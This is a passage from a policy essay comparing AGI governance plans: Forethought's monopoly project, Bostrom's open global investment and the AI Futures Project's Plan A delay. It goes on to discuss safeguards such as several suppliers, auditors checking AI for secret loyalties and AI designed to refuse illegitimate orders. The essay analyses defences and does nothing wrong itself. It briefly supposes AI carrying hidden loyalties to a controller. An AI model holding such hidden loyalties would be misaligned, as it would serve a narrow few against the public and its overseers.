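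Another objection is that a monopoly is easier to capture than a competitive industry. If a leader took control of one of three competing companies, the other two could resist, but whoever captured a single merged project would have no rival. Forethought counts the abuse of concentrated power among its main worries about the plan, and well-regulated private development might be safer in this respect. Forethought still prefers the monopoly because a project without close competitors could slow down at dangerous moments.

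The plan would probably bring AGI sooner, however, because it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. This is a considerable risk, because the members would lose some of the time they need to make the safeguards work.

### Shares in the company instead of seats on the board

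*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes a less drastic change. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by their government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This is close to how companies already develop AI, and it relies on familiar laws about property and corporate duties. It could start quickly, and it would give many more people a financial stake than a secret national project would.

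A financial stake does not by itself give anyone control. After Anthropic's listing, the public could buy its shares, but the founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters. Even if more people owned shares, the rich would own more of them than the poor. The poorest people could not spare $20, and if every person in a country of 50 million did invest that much in a company worth $1 trillion, together they would own 0.1 percent of it.

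Once the company succeeded, shareholders would depend on courts to enforce their rights and on the company's home government to respect them. That government could tax away foreigners' profits or take over the company. Foreign investors might have some protection if their own governments could retaliate, but that would depend on what those governments could still withhold.

Bostrom's proposal would be stronger if foreign shareholders elected some directors and those directors could block changes to the AI's basic instructions. Governments could also buy shares for citizens who have no savings. But votes attached to shares give the most power to those who own the most. Open investment could therefore make a company answer to many owners without letting most of the people it affected take part in governing it.

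### Plan A: two governments and ten more years

*AI 2040*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends slowing down. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, warned that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

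Plan A rests on an agreement to regulate frontier AI jointly. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that would let both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped with some of the writing, calls the joint regime the plan's linchpin. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The two powers would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power.

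This gives Plan A a sanction that could still work after most people had lost their economic leverage, because neither government would need the other's workers or taxes to punish a breach. The sanction would work only until either side found a way to protect its data centres, and a false alarm could be disastrous. But unlike a duty to negotiate, it gives each government an immediate reason to keep its promise to the other.

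It does not give either government a similar reason to keep promises to its own citizens or to the rest of the world. Two leaders who could destroy each other's data centres might still agree to leave everyone else out. By keeping the two countries roughly level, Plan A would reduce the risk that an autocracy overtakes the democracies, which is one of nonplus's two largest routes. It would do less to stop an elected leader from working with a company to stay in power. Public research and dozens of capable companies would make such a partnership less valuable, but only if the leader could not also control the other companies.

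In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence arrives. A general strike would have lost most of its force by then, so other safeguards would already have to be in place. Citizens who wanted a stronger say over AI would have to win it in the first half of the delay, while employers and governments still needed them.

Delay also has drawbacks. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that slowing progress would hold back useful inventions and so make the world worse for no reason. The objection is partly right, because people who are ill now may die before a treatment arrives. But it assumes that the danger is small, and Plan A would still allow a great deal of AI in the meantime. Neither point would easily justify a delay that its leaders used only to entrench themselves.

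Enforcement is the other difficulty. Each country would have to be confident that the other had no secret project. Public research helps because a secret project gains less of an advantage when dozens of companies are close to the frontier. But it also makes the ingredients of dangerous systems more widely available, so the agreement would have to control computing power well. The two governments might not agree at all. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, though its headline warned against relying on them to slow AI down.

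### Safeguards that do not depend on being needed

Some protections would help under any of these plans. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company's leaders control them all. AI projects should have enforceable rules against misuse, let auditors look for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with other bodies. A legislature, a court or an opposition party could then use AI as capable as the executive's to examine its actions.

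Several suppliers may be less independent than they appear. Cotra points out that companies are likely to train their systems in similar ways, so they may share the same faults. The government might also be every supplier's largest customer. Auditors should therefore answer to a body outside the executive, preferably more than one, and have funding that the executive cannot cut off.

Governments could also have the AI itself designed to refuse illegitimate orders, as Anthropic has tried to do with Claude. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project's instructions should prevent its AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The instructions could also require the AI to stop obeying a governing board whose term has expired.

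That protection depends on the rules for changing it. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution, and a government could presumably retrain a military system that refused its orders. Such changes should therefore require the consent of people whom the AI's controller cannot appoint, dismiss or replace with machines. Elected representatives from inside and outside the controller's country could share power over these changes, and courts could block any made without them. The representatives would need access to the system and technical help to understand it.

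A holder is more likely to accept these limits while it still needs chips, researchers, investors and allies. OpenAI, for example, made concessions when it needed approval for its new structure. Governments and suppliers could make their help conditional on similar commitments now. They could then use the powers they obtain, for example by carrying out an inspection or refusing to renew a licence, to find out whether those powers work before anyone has to rely on them against a superintelligence.
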